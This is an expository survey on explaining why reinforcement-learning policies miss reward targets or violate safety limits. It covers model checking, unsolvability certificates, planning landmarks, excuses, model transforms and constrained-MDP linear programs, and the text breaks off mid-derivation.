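# Explaining Why a Reinforcement-Learning Policy Misses Its Reward Target or Breaks Its Safety Limits

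## What can keep a learned policy from meeting its target?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the step. Over many attempts it learns a policy, which is a rule, often a neural network, that picks an action in each situation. The policy may collect less reward than its designers expected, or it may lead the agent into situations they wanted it to avoid. Explaining the failure means identifying its cause, which determines the remedy. More training can correct bad behavior that the network has learned, but if no network could reach the target, someone has to change the target or the environment.

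### States, actions and values

Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process (MDP). In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) defines an MDP as a finite set of states with one initial state, a finite set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and labels such as "goal" or "collision" that mark what is true in a state. The next state depends only on the current state and action.

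In a small example, a robot makes a single choice between a short and a long route to its goal. On the short route, it earns 10 if it arrives, but with probability 0.1 it ends in the river and earns 0. On the long route, it always arrives and earns 6.

The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run from start to end. Many authors discount later rewards. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) defines the return from time $t$ as $G_t=\sum_{i\ge 0}\gamma^i r_{t+i}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma=1$, every reward counts in full, as it does for the robot. The value $V^\pi(s)$ of a policy $\pi$ is its average return from state $s$. Always taking the short route has value $0.9\cdot 10+0.1\cdot 0=9$, and always taking the long route has value 6.

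The best value over all policies, $V^*(s)$, is the yardstick for most of what follows. One obtains it from the Bellman optimality equation, which in the notation of Qing and colleagues reads

$$Q^*(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[R(s,a)+\gamma\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\big].$$

$Q^*(s,a)$ is the expected return of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterward. At the robot's starting state, $Q^*$ is 9 for the short route and 6 for the long one, so $V^*=9$.

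### Targets and limits

A policy may be required to meet a reward target, which is a minimum expected return, or a safety limit, which is a maximum allowed probability or cost of harm. *Safe Policy Improvement in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2022) describes a constrained MDP as an ordinary MDP with a cost function and a threshold added for each limit. Suppose the robot incurs a cost of 1 if it enters the river and 0 otherwise. Its expected cost is then the probability that it enters the river, which is 0.1 on the short route and 0 on the long one.

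Verification researchers prefer to write limits as logical formulas. In probabilistic computation tree logic, the formula $P_{\le 0.01}(\lozenge\, collision)$ requires that the robot's probability of ever colliding is at most 0.01. A stronger formula, $P_{\ge 0.99}(\neg collision\ U\ goal)$, requires that the robot reaches the goal without a collision on the way with probability at least 0.99. Gross points out that a reward function cannot enforce such a bound, since a penalty for collisions only trades them off against progress. For example, with a penalty of 20 for falling into the river, the short route is still worth 7, which is more than the long route. The long route becomes better only when the penalty exceeds 30, and a designer must already know the risk of falling to calculate that threshold.

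So a training run can do exactly what its designers specified and still produce a policy that breaks a limit. *Temporal Behavior Trees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same point about a reward that measures the margin by which an episode satisfies a specification. Under such a reward, a policy that usually succeeds by a wide margin but sometimes fails can outscore one that always succeeds narrowly.

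The word "fail" is also ambiguous. *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies* (2024) defines a policy failure as a single episode whose return stays below a threshold. By that standard the short route fails one time in ten, although its average return of 9 meets a target of 8. The requirements discussed here concern averages and probabilities unless stated for a single episode.

### The induced chain and the model checker

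Once a policy fixes the action in every state, the MDP reduces to the induced Markov chain, in which only chance determines the next state. For the short-route policy, this chain branches once, from the start to the goal with probability 0.9 and to the river with probability 0.1. According to *COOL-MC* (2026), a paper on verifying and explaining policies for bridge maintenance, the induced chain fully characterizes the policy's observable behavior, including the states it visits and the probabilities of all outcomes.

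Model checking computes whether such a chain satisfies a property, or with what probability, whereas simulation only estimates that probability. The robot has a 12 percent chance (0.9 to the twentieth power) of staying dry in all twenty trial runs of the short route, and an engineer who stopped there would see no risk. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) divides the work of the model checker Storm into three steps: build the model, solve Bellman-type equations, and, with extra computation, extract diagnostic information such as the best policy. Storm can also compute the best and worst values over all policies instead of evaluating a single one. Its results have a small numerical error, which the user controls.

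### Three ways to miss

If the robot's designers set a target of 9.5 but the best achievable value is 9, the task is unsolvable regardless of training.

Suppose instead they ask for a return of 8 and a river risk of at most 0.05. The short route meets the target but breaks the limit, the long route stays within the limit but misses the target, and choosing between them at random does not satisfy both requirements. This is a conflict, the kind of unsolvability in which each requirement can be met on its own but no policy meets them all. Optimization researchers call such a set of requirements an irreducible infeasible subsystem. *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces* (2026) defines it as a set of constraints that cannot all be satisfied together, although every proper subset can be satisfied. This definition keeps irrelevant requirements out of the explanation. For example,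 a speed limit that both routes respect does not belong to the set.

If we lower the target to 5 and keep the risk limit at 0.05, the long route meets both. A policy that always takes the short route then commits a policy fault, which is a failure on a task that another policy could solve. Its return of 9 is well above the target and the highest of any policy, so it fails only because it exceeds the risk limit.

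The same comparisons work on models too large to solve by hand. Volk and colleagues analyze a children's board game in which players must pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. Their model has about 22,500 states. Storm computes that the best strategy wins with probability 0.6314, so a target of 0.7 is unsolvable. The highest average game length any strategy can achieve is 22.34 rounds, but no strategy that wins at least 60 percent of the time can reach it, so the two requirements conflict. The strategy most likely to win picks all the cherries with probability 0.7726, while another strategy does so with probability 0.9121. A cherry target of 0.9 is therefore achievable, and the first strategy is at fault for missing it.

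### Whose failure is it?

Steinmetz, Fiser and colleagues (2022), in *Debugging a Policy*, objected that earlier testers looked for situations where a policy fails without checking whether the failure was avoidable. They define a bug as a state $s$ where $|V^\pi(s)-V^*(s)|>0$, that is, where some other policy does better. A policy can have a bug in this sense and still meet its target. The long route counts as a bug because its return is 3 below the optimum, but it still meets a target of 5.

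*Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis* (2020) ran 15,000 driving simulations for each setting and sorted the failures by whether a different maneuver would have prevented them. Around half could have been avoided by a modification specific to the planner under test. The rest could have been avoided only by a modification that ignored how the planner works, or could not have been avoided at all. Blaming the planner's own settings for every failure would therefore have been wrong about half the time.

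One better policy, such as the long route, is enough to prove a fault. Steinmetz and colleagues analyzed whether bounds on the optimal value could replace the search for a better policy and found that they mostly could not. An overly optimistic bound adds nothing by itself, and a pessimistic one helps only if it already beats the policy, which amounts to having found a better solution. An optimistic bound can prove unsolvability, however, because it applies to every policy. No route yields more than 10, so a target of 11 is unreachable. Ruling out a target of 9.5 requires the exact calculation.

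Knowing that a better policy exists does not locate the mistake. If a car accelerates toward a wall, every earlier state of the drive from which a safe policy existed also counts as a bug, including the corner it turned 27 steps before. Jain, Sherbakov and colleagues (2025) give this example in *Policy Safety Testing in Non-Deterministic Planning* and narrow the blame to a decision that can lead from a state where a safe policy exists to a next state where none does. The robot's choice of the short route is such a decision. However, they count a policy as safe only if no possible outcome is unsafe, so the short route would remain a fault even under a generous limit of 0.2.

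A policy's faults can also be confined to very few states. Gross had large language models write the weights of small policy networks directly and then correct them against a dataset of optimal actions. In one run, the correction raised agreement with the dataset to 98.4 percent, but the network then violated a safety requirement on fuel reserves that it had previously met. After one round of feedback from the model checker, the network met the requirement again.

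All these judgments depend on the set of allowed policies and on the model. In a variant of the orchard game in which another player secretly steals fruit before the start, players who could see the trees would win with probability 0.666, while players who cannot see them reach only 0.660. Only players who can see the trees could meet a target between those values. The model matters far more. When Volk and colleagues let each probability of the die vary by 1/36 around 1/6, the best winning probability ranged from 0.4315 when the variation worked against the players to 0.7961 when it worked for them. A target of 0.6 that is solvable with a fair die can therefore become unsolvable after a small change in the die's probabilities. An engineer who estimates transition probabilities from data should expect some of that spread.

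### Verdicts, certificates and explanations

For the target of 9.5, the verdict is just "unsolvable". A certificate adds evidence that a machine can check without redoing the search. Here it could be the value 9 for the start state, together with two inequalities: $9\ge 0.9\cdot 10+0.1\cdot 0$ for the short route and $9\ge 6$ for the long one. Together, these prove that no policy earns more than 9. A designer who wants to fix the problem needs a different kind of explanation, one that identifies the obstacle and what would remove it. In this case, the crossing fails too often, and if its risk fell from 0.1 to 0.05, the short route would earn exactly 9.5.

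*From Verification to Causality-based Explications* (2021) says that model checking provides "knowledge that" a system does or does not satisfy its specification, justified by a certificate or counterexample, but usually no understanding of why. A counterexample, the evidence that a system violates a property, can also be enormous, which makes the violation even harder to understand. *Counterfactual Causality for Reachability and Safety based on Distance Functions* (2023) gives this size as the reason researchers began to distill causes from counterexamples.

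A plain-language explanation of a certificate can still omit or misstate facts. *Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) uses one neural network to turn a certificate into prose and a second to turn the prose back into a certificate, so that a program can compare the facts in the two. In one example, the prose preserved seven of eight facts and added none; the missing fact was a state on the path to a violation. The check catches errors and omissions like this but does not show whether the omitted state was the one that mattered.

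### What each method has to know

The most demanding methods need an exact model with every transition probability. Proofs that no policy succeeds usually require such a model, as do exact risk figures and most shields, which block actions whose risk is too high. The policy itself can remain a black box. According to Gross, the tool COOL-MC queries the policy for its action in each state the policy can reach and builds the induced chain from those actions.

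Someone who has a simulator but no model can run the policy, change an action and run it again. This is enough to find failures, and often to prove that a failure was avoidable in that run. Proving that a failure was unavoidable is rarely possible this way, because a search that finds no better policy may have been too short.

Other methods read the network's weights, which makes it possible to reason about all inputs at once. For example, Gross uses the difference $\mathrm{relu}(f-c+1)-\mathrm{relu}(f-c)$, where $f$ is a whole-number feature and relu replaces negative numbers with zero. This difference equals 1 exactly when $f\ge c$. An analyst can read the threshold $c$ from the weights, whereas sampling would have to find it by chance. The weights don't show where an action leads, so a claim about safety still needs a description of which actions are unsafe.

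The easiest material to obtain is a record of past episodes. Some methods combine it with other inputs. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2025) describes the abstract policy graph, a condensed map of an agent's behavior that is built from recorded interactions, the policy and a value function. Records leave out whatever the agent never tried. If the robot only ever took the short route, its log includes the river but not the long route, and nobody could tell from the log whether the policy was at fault or the task was unsolvable.

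### Where the question comes from

Three research fields arrived at this question separately. Formal verification has produced counterexamples since its first successes with model checking. Planning, which computes courses of action from a model of the task, had explanations of why a plan is valid by the early 1990s. Explanations for reinforcement learning came later, and early work often borrowed tools made for classifiers, which show what influenced a decision but not where it leads. Qing and colleagues observe that the field still has no agreed definition of its subject. Saulières reviews over 250 papers and sorts them by whether they explain a policy, a sequence of interactions or a single action. All three categories concern what the agent did, so the scheme has no place for the question of whether any agent could have done better.

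*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs* (Junges, Jansen and colleagues, 2015) is an early example of combining learning with verification. It first computes a set of safe strategies, then lets the agent explore only within that set. This prevents failures but does not show how to explain them. By 2026 the literature on verifying learned policies had grown, and *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls it "conceptually fragmented".

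The complaint extends beyond verification. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making*, an overview by Baier, Keane and colleagues for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, argues that the split into planning, reinforcement learning and robotics has "hindered the transfer of insights and methods". Its main example is model reconciliation, a planning method that corrects a user's mistaken picture of the task. According to the paper, the method applies just as well to learned policies, but very little work has used it for them. Planning, in turn, has made little use of techniques for summarizing learned policies, although its solutions can be as complicated.

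The overview is short and selective, and it does not treat formal verification as a separate field, so it leaves out the division between verification and the fields it covers, which matters for studying failures. Some work does combine methods from both sides. Steinmetz and colleagues applied fuzzing, a software-testing method that randomly varies test inputs, to policies for planning tasks, and *COOL-MC* combines model checking and explanation methods in one tool. Both still require someone to write a model of the task.

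## How is it explained that no policy can reach the goal?

Ruling out a return of 9.5 in the river example took an exact calculation with probabilities. The problem is simpler when nothing is random and the only requirement is to reach a goal. Researchers in classical planning study this case and were the first to work out how to explain to a person why a task has no solution.

### Planning tasks and proofs for machines

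Sreedharan, Srivastava and colleagues (2019), in *Why Couldn't You do that?*, write a planning task as $\langle F,A,I,G\rangle$. $F$ is a set of facts that can be true or false, $A$ a set of actions, $I$ the initial state and $G$ the goal. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the agent can take it, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from $I$ to a state where $G$ holds, and a task without a plan is unsolvable. Such a task is in effect an MDP in which every action has one outcome, so if no plan reaches the goal, no policy does either.

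*Coming Up with Good Excuses* (Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a robot that must get from room 0 to room 1. Door 1 leads to room 1, door 2 leads to room 2, and both are locked. The key to door 1 is in room 2 and the key to door 2 is in room 1, so the robot cannot leave room 0.

One kind of certificate for such a task is a set of states that includes the initial state, includes no goal state, and has no action leading out of it. An agent that starts in the set can therefore never reach the goal. For the robot, the initial state alone forms such a set, because no action is possible in it. In larger tasks the set can be so big that only a program can check it. Sreedharan and colleagues cite certificates and proofs of unsolvability that Eriksson, Röger and Helmert developed in 2017 and 2018, and object that they suit automatic verification better than human understanding.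 Even the robot's one-state certificate proves only that the robot is stuck and doesn't show that each key lies behind the other door.

### The first subgoal out of reach

People tend to break a long task into subgoals, so an explanation could name a subgoal that every plan requires but the agent cannot reach. However, an unsolvable task has no plans to extract subgoals from. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore simplify the task until it becomes solvable.

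Deleting some facts from a task's description, including from the preconditions of actions, simplifies the task. This can remove obstacles but never adds any, so every plan for the full task also works in the simplified one. Therefore, if the simplified task is unsolvable, the full task is too. If every plan for the simplified task reaches a subgoal, any plan for the full task would also have to reach it.

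The simplified versions form a lattice, ordered by which facts each one leaves out. The method searches this lattice for an unsolvable version with as little detail as possible, since fewer facts are easier for a person to follow. It then moves one level up, to a version that has a plan, and extracts the landmarks, which are conditions that every plan must make true at some point, and their order. Finally, it tests the landmarks one by one in the unsolvable version and reports the first that no sequence of actions can achieve.

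The tests must account for order, because an agent might be able to reach a landmark only by skipping an earlier one. The method therefore makes each landmark the goal of a new planning task, with extra facts that record which landmarks the agent has already reached. If every landmark is reachable in its task, the method reports the original goal as unreachable.

In the key-and-door task, suppose we delete the fact that door 2 is locked. The robot can now walk into room 2, pick up the key to door 1, go back, unlock door 1 and enter room 1. Every plan includes these steps. When we restore the lock, the robot can't reach the first landmark, being in room 2. The explanation is that the robot needs to enter room 2 to get the key to door 1, but door 2 is locked.

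If we delete the lock on door 1 instead, the robot walks straight into room 1 and the only landmark is the goal. The explanation is then that the robot cannot enter room 1, which the user already knew. So how useful the explanation is depends on which facts the simplification leaves out.

Sreedharan and colleagues tie that choice to what the user knows. A user who expected a solution presumably lacks some facts about the task, but the system has no information about which ones. It therefore starts from the most simplified versions of the task that have a plan and looks for a set of facts that makes all of them unsolvable when added. The same set also works for a user who knows more, because adding detail cannot make an unsolvable task solvable. The explanation includes these facts along with the unreachable subgoal.

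The same method handles requests for a particular kind of solution. In one example, a user wants a single taxi for herself and three friends, but a new city rule allows at most two passengers. Her request rules out taking two taxis, and "holding three passengers" is the subgoal that the taxi cannot reach. The system encodes such a request as extra facts and actions that track whether a plan complies with it, then treats the result as an ordinary unsolvable task.

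Sreedharan and colleagues showed about 120 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers a dialogue about delivering a package and asked which explanation they preferred. In the first study, the options were the unreachable landmark alone, the landmark with one failed example plan, or three failed example plans. Of 39 valid responses, 94.8 percent favored an option with a landmark. The second study replaced the option of three failed plans with a single failed plan, and 75.4 percent of 60 responses favored an option with a landmark. Random choices would have given 67 percent, since two of the three options included a landmark. The first result is therefore strong evidence that people dislike long lists of failures. The second is only about five people above chance, so it is weak evidence that people want landmarks. Neither study tested whether the explanation helped anyone fix the task.

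Average explanation times ranged from 0.8 seconds for an elevator task to 365 seconds for a planetary rover task. Knowing the user's picture of the task saved little time. The rover explanation still took 339 seconds, and in two of the five domains the search was slower with that knowledge. However, Sreedharan and colleagues made these tasks unsolvable by forbidding plans to pass one of the original landmarks, which is exactly the kind of obstacle their method looks for.

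### Waypoints for a rover with a battery

A battery's changing charge is hard to represent with facts that are only true or false. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (Sarwar and Ray, 2025) applies the idea of unreachable subgoals to hybrid systems, which combine discrete steps with quantities that change continuously. The paper models such a system as a graph of locations. Each location has its own equations, such as one for how fast the battery drains there, and moving to another location can require a quantity to be within a certain range. The task also limits the number of actions in a plan.

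Their main example is a rover on a grid of 25 cells, some blocked by mountains and craters. It starts in cell 11 with 10 units of charge and has to collect soil in cell 1 and rock in cell 14, then reach a base station in cell 25. The battery drains at a rate of 1 in ordinary cells, 2 in the two sampling cells and 3 on slopes.

The algorithm first lists every path from start to goal within the action limit, ignoring the battery. It writes each path as a string of cell numbers and computes their longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of cells that appears in every string in the same order, with gaps allowed. For the rover, this is 11, 6, 1, 2, 3, 8, 13, 14, 25. Sarwar and Ray call these cells inevitable waypoints because every plan within the limit must pass through them.

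Next, the algorithm restores the battery and uses a model checker called BACH to check whether the rover can reach each waypoint, in order. The first unreachable waypoint, here cell 13, is the explanation. If the rover spends one unit of time in each cell, the six waypoints before cell 13 use $1+1+2+1+3+3=11$ units of charge, one more than the rover has. Cell 13 is where the plan fails, but an engineer still has to work out that the slopes in cells 3 and 8 drained the battery.

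The limit on actions is necessary because planning for hybrid systems is undecidable in general, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. Sarwar (2025), in his doctoral thesis *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, points out that when a planner finds no plan for such a system, it is unclear whether no plan exists or the planner has run into this undecidability. BACH gives a definite answer, but only for runs up to the limit. A rover task that is unsolvable in 12 actions might be solvable in 30, for instance if the rover could detour to a charger.

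Changing the action limit also changes the waypoints. In a warehouse of 36 cells, a limit of 12 actions gives six waypoints between start and goal, while a limit of 17 leaves only the first four because longer paths can avoid the last two. The robot fails at the fourth waypoint under both limits, even if it stops at the charging station, so an engineer could try a larger battery or move the station closer. In all the benchmarks, the reported location of the failure stayed the same when Sarwar and Ray raised the limit.

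However, memory use rises steeply as the limit increases. For the rover, raising the limit from 12 to 20 increased the number of paths from 3 to 34,361 and memory use from 7.5 to 471.6 megabytes. The largest test, a warehouse with 100 cells, took 25 seconds and over 1.4 gigabytes with a limit of 15. In two other benchmarks, a robot moving in a plane and a nuclear reactor, the paths share no location except the start and the goal, so the algorithm can report only that the goal is unreachable. Sarwar and Ray measured time and memory but did not test whether waypoints help engineers find faults.

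### Excuses

Göbelbecker and colleagues look for a small change that would make the task solvable, which they call an excuse. An excuse suggests what the user can do about the failure, whereas knowing where a plan breaks down does not. The work was motivated by a household robot whose camera sometimes failed to detect an object on a table. If the user's command required that object, the planner found no plan, and the robot could not tell the user what was missing.

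An excuse changes the initial state, possibly by adding new objects. It may not delete objects or change a fact that contributes directly to the goal, since otherwise it could just state that the goal is already met, as in "the robot is already in room 1". Göbelbecker and colleagues also considered changing the goal or the available actions. They rejected changing the goal because ignoring a goal hardly explains why it can't be reached. They set aside changing the actions because there are far more ways to change them than to change the initial state.

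Many excuses usually remain, so they are ranked. An excuse is acceptable if no part of it is superfluous. Moving both keys into room 0 would make the key-and-door task solvable, but it is not an acceptable excuse because moving either key is enough. The robot can enter room 1 directly with the key to door 1, or use the key to door 2 to fetch the other key first.

Some acceptable excuses need explaining themselves. "Door 1 should have been unlocked" is acceptable, but the robot could unlock that door itself if it had the key. Under the definition, whatever the plan needed at the start, here an unlocked door 1, therefore becomes a new goal. If a different change would let the robot achieve that goal, that change is a better excuse. This process tends to lead back to facts that the robot cannot change.

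Two excuses can also account for each other. If door 2 were unlocked, the robot could eventually get the key to door 2, and if it had that key, it could unlock the door. Göbelbecker and colleagues accept both excuses as good. They call the lowest-cost good excuses perfect, using costs that the designer assigns to changes in each fact.

Looking for an excuse is not much harder than planning. If the number of new objects an excuse may add is limited to a polynomial in the size of the task, deciding whether an excuse exists is in the same complexity class as deciding whether a plan exists. If the number is unlimited, no algorithm can always decide whether an excuse exists, at least for planning languages in which actions apply to arbitrary objects.

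Sreedharan and colleagues argue that an excuse does not really explain why a task is unsolvable, as do Sarwar and Ray. That seems right for a user who mistakenly believes that door 2 is open, because she needs to learn about the lock. But the excuse is more useful to someone who can move a key. The proof that the task is unsolvable has to come before either the excuse or the explanation.

### Changing the environment until the agent behaves as expected

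Excuses assume a planner that knows exactly what each action does. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) extends the idea to agents that learn, and allows changes to any part of the environment. An observer expects the learning agent, called the actor, to behave in a certain way. An explainer then looks for a change to the environment that would make the actor behave as the observer expected.

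In the paper's example, the actor is a taxi that has to pick up a passenger. The observer expects it to drive toward the passenger, but it first drives somewhere else. The explainer removes the walls from its model of the environment and retrains the taxi, which still makes the detour. Next, it removes the rule that the taxi needs fuel to move. The retrained taxi drives straight to the passenger, so the fuel rule explains the detour, which led to a gas station.

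Formally, the input consists of an MDP $M$, the actor's learning algorithm, an anticipated policy $\tilde\pi$, which may cover only some states, and a finite set of transforms, each of which turns one MDP into another. A sequence of transforms maps every original state $s$ to a new state $\phi(s)$ and every original action $a$ to a new action $\psi(a)$. The actor trains in the new MDP and learns a policy $\pi'$. The sequence counts as an explanation if

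$$\pi'(\phi(s))=\psi(\tilde\pi(s))$$

for every state $s$ that the anticipated policy covers. Among all such sequences, the explainer wants the one that changes the MDP least, according to a given measure of distance.

The experiments used five kinds of transform, all borrowed from methods that speed up planning. The explainer can ignore a feature of the state, drop a precondition of an action, or let facts stay true after an action that would make them false. If actions have random outcomes, it can keep only the most likely outcome or let the agent choose the outcome.

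The basic search works like Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths. It starts from the original environment, extends sequences by one transform at a time, and always continues with the sequence that has changed the environment least so far. If adding a transform never reduces the distance from the original environment, the first explanation it finds is also the smallest change. The search takes a lot of computation because it trains an agent again for every candidate, so Finkelstein and colleagues tried two shortcuts. One starts from the policy the agent has already learned and updates it first near the change. The other tests a group of transforms together, such as removing all walls, and skips the individual ones if the group doesn't affect the actor's policy.

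They tested these methods in 12 environments, including Frozen Lake (a grid with slippery ice), the taxi, the puzzle game Sokoban and two environments with several agents. Agents trained for 600,000 to a million episodes in each environment, and the search combined at most three transforms. The basic search matched the anticipated policy in the largest share of states, but in one environment it took more than seven times as long as the search with both shortcuts. With the shortcuts, the search still matched the policy in at least 84 percent of states in all the environments with one agent.

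One objection is that some transform can always be found. For example, a transform could map every action to the same single action. Both sides of the equation would then be equal for any behavior, so this transform would "explain" all of them. Finkelstein and colleagues acknowledge that suitable mappings exist for any two policies. They reply that the input must contain only transforms that are meaningful to the observer, and that the explainer should prefer small changes.

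The reply works, but it depends on someone choosing the list of changes well. Finding a match in a short list of plausible changes is informative because the search could have failed, but a longer list makes an accidental match more likely. Even a meaningful transform can misrepresent what the observer believes. Someone who knows that taxis need fuel but believes the tank is full would be surprised by the same detour, and removing the fuel rule would resolve that surprise just as well. The experiments could not reveal such mistakes because the observers were simulated. A planner computed their expectations from a version of the environment with some features missing, so the experimenters had created the kind of difference that the transforms could account for. Finkelstein and colleagues leave tests with people to future work.

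The method is also limited in explaining unreachable goals, because it compares actions and not returns. In the river example, if an observer expects the robot to take the short route and it does, there is nothing to explain, even though no policy reaches the target of 9.5. An engineer could keep the search but change the stopping condition to "the agent meets the target". Letting the robot choose its outcome would then raise the best return from 9 to 10, showing that chance is the obstacle. Targets that conflict with a safety limit need numerical methods that handle both requirements together.

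### Making a bad goal unreachable

The same tools can serve safety if the goal describes something that should never happen, such as an accident. The designer then wants the task to be unsolvable, because any plan would lead to that outcome. *Planning Task Shielding* (Pozanco, Totis and colleagues, 2026) looks for the smallest set of changes to the actions that makes the task unsolvable. Despite its name, the method repairs the description of the system in advance rather than watching an agent and blocking its actions, as a shield does.

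One example is an office workflow for approving applications. Applications can be escalated because of concerns about the client, and an application should never be both escalated and approved. A planner finds that an employee can reach this state by submitting an application, escalating it, and then approving it directly. One repair is to require a safe client before direct approval. Another is to delete "escalated" from the effects of the escalation step. Both make the bad state unreachable, but after the second, the escalation step no longer escalates the application.

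Pozanco and colleagues allow only changes that make actions more restrictive: adding a precondition, removing a fact that an action makes true, or adding a fact that it makes false. They prove that none of these changes can create a new plan, so blocking one route to the bad state never opens another, a guarantee that an engineer doesn't have when editing the workflow by hand.

Three approaches to finding changes that make a bad goal unreachable have been compared. The first lists all plans that do not visit a state twice and uses an optimization program to find the fewest changes that block them all. The second searches through combinations of changes. Whenever the bad goal is still reachable, the planner returns a plan that reaches it, and the search then considers only changes that block this plan. The third picks the part of the goal that the fewest actions can make true and removes that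 effect from those actions.

On 90 test tasks, the third approach always succeeded and was the fastest, but on 40 synthetic tasks it made on average 47.8 percent more changes than necessary. A search that tries all small combinations first finds the fewest possible changes, but it solved only 42 of the 90 tasks within the time and memory limits. Listing all plans is often infeasible, and a partial list can make the optimization program fail. With only ten plans as input, it failed on all 30 of the larger synthetic tasks because it blocked those ten and left others open.

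The objection to transforms also applies here. In a block-stacking task, some repairs added the precondition that block d is on top of itself, which can never be true, so the action becomes useless and the bad goal unreachable. Pozanco and colleagues suggest disallowing such changes, much as Finkelstein and colleagues restrict their transforms. That would prevent absurd preconditions, but the formal problem doesn't require legitimate goals to remain reachable, so a workflow in which nobody can approve anything is a valid solution. A designer would have to run the planner again to check the goals that should still be reachable.

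### When nobody has the model

These proofs require a complete description of the actions. Without one, an agent's failure to reach the goal in training doesn't prove that no policy can reach it. Suppose an agent must make 20 correct choices in a row, each between two options, and a single mistake ends the episode. An agent that chooses at random succeeds about once in a million episodes. After a million episodes, there is still a 39 percent chance that it has never reached the goal, although a perfect policy exists. The search by Finkelstein and colleagues has the same weakness, since a transform that makes the goal reachable helps only if the retrained agent finds the goal.

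A system with access to a simulator can recover parts of the missing description. *Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) presents a method that learns preconditions this way and expresses them in the user's terms. The user lists concepts, such as "on a ladder" or "skull on the left", and a classifier for each concept detects whether it applies in a given state. When the user proposes an alternative to the agent's plan, the system explains why the alternative fails or has a higher cost.

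One of their examples comes from the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the agent jumps over a skull to reach a key. The user asks why it doesn't walk left instead. The simulator shows that this move fails, and the algorithm lists every concept absent from the state where it fails, since any of them could be the missing precondition. It then takes random walks from states along the two plans and tries the same move in each state it visits. If the move succeeds in a state where a listed concept is absent, the move evidently does not need that concept, and the algorithm crosses it off. In this example, only "skull not on the left" remains. If no concept remains, the algorithm reports that the user's vocabulary lacks the right one.

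A similar procedure explains costs. Sreedharan and colleagues added an attack action to the game and let the user ask why the agent doesn't attack the skull. The explanation is that attacking when the skull is on the left costs at least 500, while the agent's whole plan costs 20.

This method explains why one proposed plan fails, but not why all plans fail. It also depends on seeing the action succeed somewhere, which is a problem in unsolvable tasks. The robot in the key-and-door task cannot do anything, so random walks never leave the initial state, "enter room 1" never succeeds, and the algorithm cannot rule out any possible preconditions. If the lamp in room 0 is off, "lamp on" remains a possible precondition alongside "door 1 unlocked", and the algorithm may return either one. Sreedharan and colleagues compute a confidence score so that the system can withhold poorly supported explanations.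 A simulator that can start in any state would help more, because an engineer could place the robot next to an unlocked door and test whether it can enter room 1.

With accurate classifiers, the procedure never removes a true precondition, because the action cannot succeed without it. Too few samples therefore leave false preconditions in the list as well as the true ones. If a planner were given actions that were all learned this way, with correct effects, any plan it found would also work in the simulator. If it found no plan, a false precondition could be the reason, and the task might still be solvable.

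## Do the reward target and the safety limits contradict each other?

Landmarks and excuses apply to a single goal that no plan reaches. In the river example, the robot can earn a return of 8 or keep its risk to 0.05, but not both. Proving this requires ruling out every way of mixing the two routes and, in a larger task, every mixture of actions in every state. Linear programming can do that in one calculation if a complete model of the environment exists.

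### Counting visits instead of choices

In a constrained MDP, which adds costs and limits to an ordinary MDP, searching over policies directly is awkward because the probabilities of successive choices multiply along a path. The usual way around this is to describe a policy by its occupancy measure $\mu(s,a)$, which is how often the agent visits state $s$ and takes action $a$ there, with later visits discounted. The problem then becomes a linear program. Written out state by state, the version in *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (2025) is

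$$\begin{aligned}\max_{\mu\ge 0}\;&\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_0(s,a)\\ \text{subject to}\;&\sum_a\mu(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,d_0(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a')\quad\text{for every state }s,\\&\sum_{s,a}\mu(s,a)\,r_i(s,a)\ge\tau_i\quad\text{for every requirement }i.\end{aligned}$$

The equations account for visits to each state $s$, which the agent reaches either by starting the episode there, with probability $d_0(s)$, or by arriving from another state. Each inequality is a requirement, where $r_i$ scores the quantity that requirement $i$ constrains, with a minus sign for costs, and $\tau_i$ is the threshold. The factor $1-\gamma$ scales the visits to sum to 1, and the thresholds use the same scale.

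Every $\mu$ that satisfies the balance equations comes from the policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\mu(s,a)/\sum_{a'}\mu(s,a')$. If no $\mu$ satisfies all the constraints, no policy meets all the requirements. For episodes that are sure to end, the program also works without discounting, with $\mu$ as the expected number of visits. The robot makes one choice per episode, so its $\mu$ has two entries, $p$ for the short route and $1-p$ for the long one.

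### A proof that the two requirements conflict

The robot's return is $9p+6(1-p)=6+3p$, and its risk is $0.1p$. Therefore

$$\text{return}-30\cdot\text{risk}=6+3p-3p=6$$

for every $p$. A policy that met both requirements would have a return of at least 8 and a risk of at most 0.05, so its return minus 30 times its risk would be at least $8-1.5=6.5$. No such policy exists.

The same formulas show how far apart the requirements are. The risk limit caps $p$ at 0.5, so the best return within the limit is 7.5. A return of 8 requires $p=2/3$, which gives a risk of about 0.067.

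The weight of 30 is an application of Farkas' lemma, a theorem about linear inequalities. It says that a system $Ax\le b$ has no solution with $x\ge 0$ exactly when there is a vector $y\ge 0$ with $A^\top y\ge 0$ and $b^\top y<0$. In other words, if the inequalities contradict each other, one can always multiply them by suitable weights and add them up to get an obviously false statement. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the probabilities of the short and the long route:

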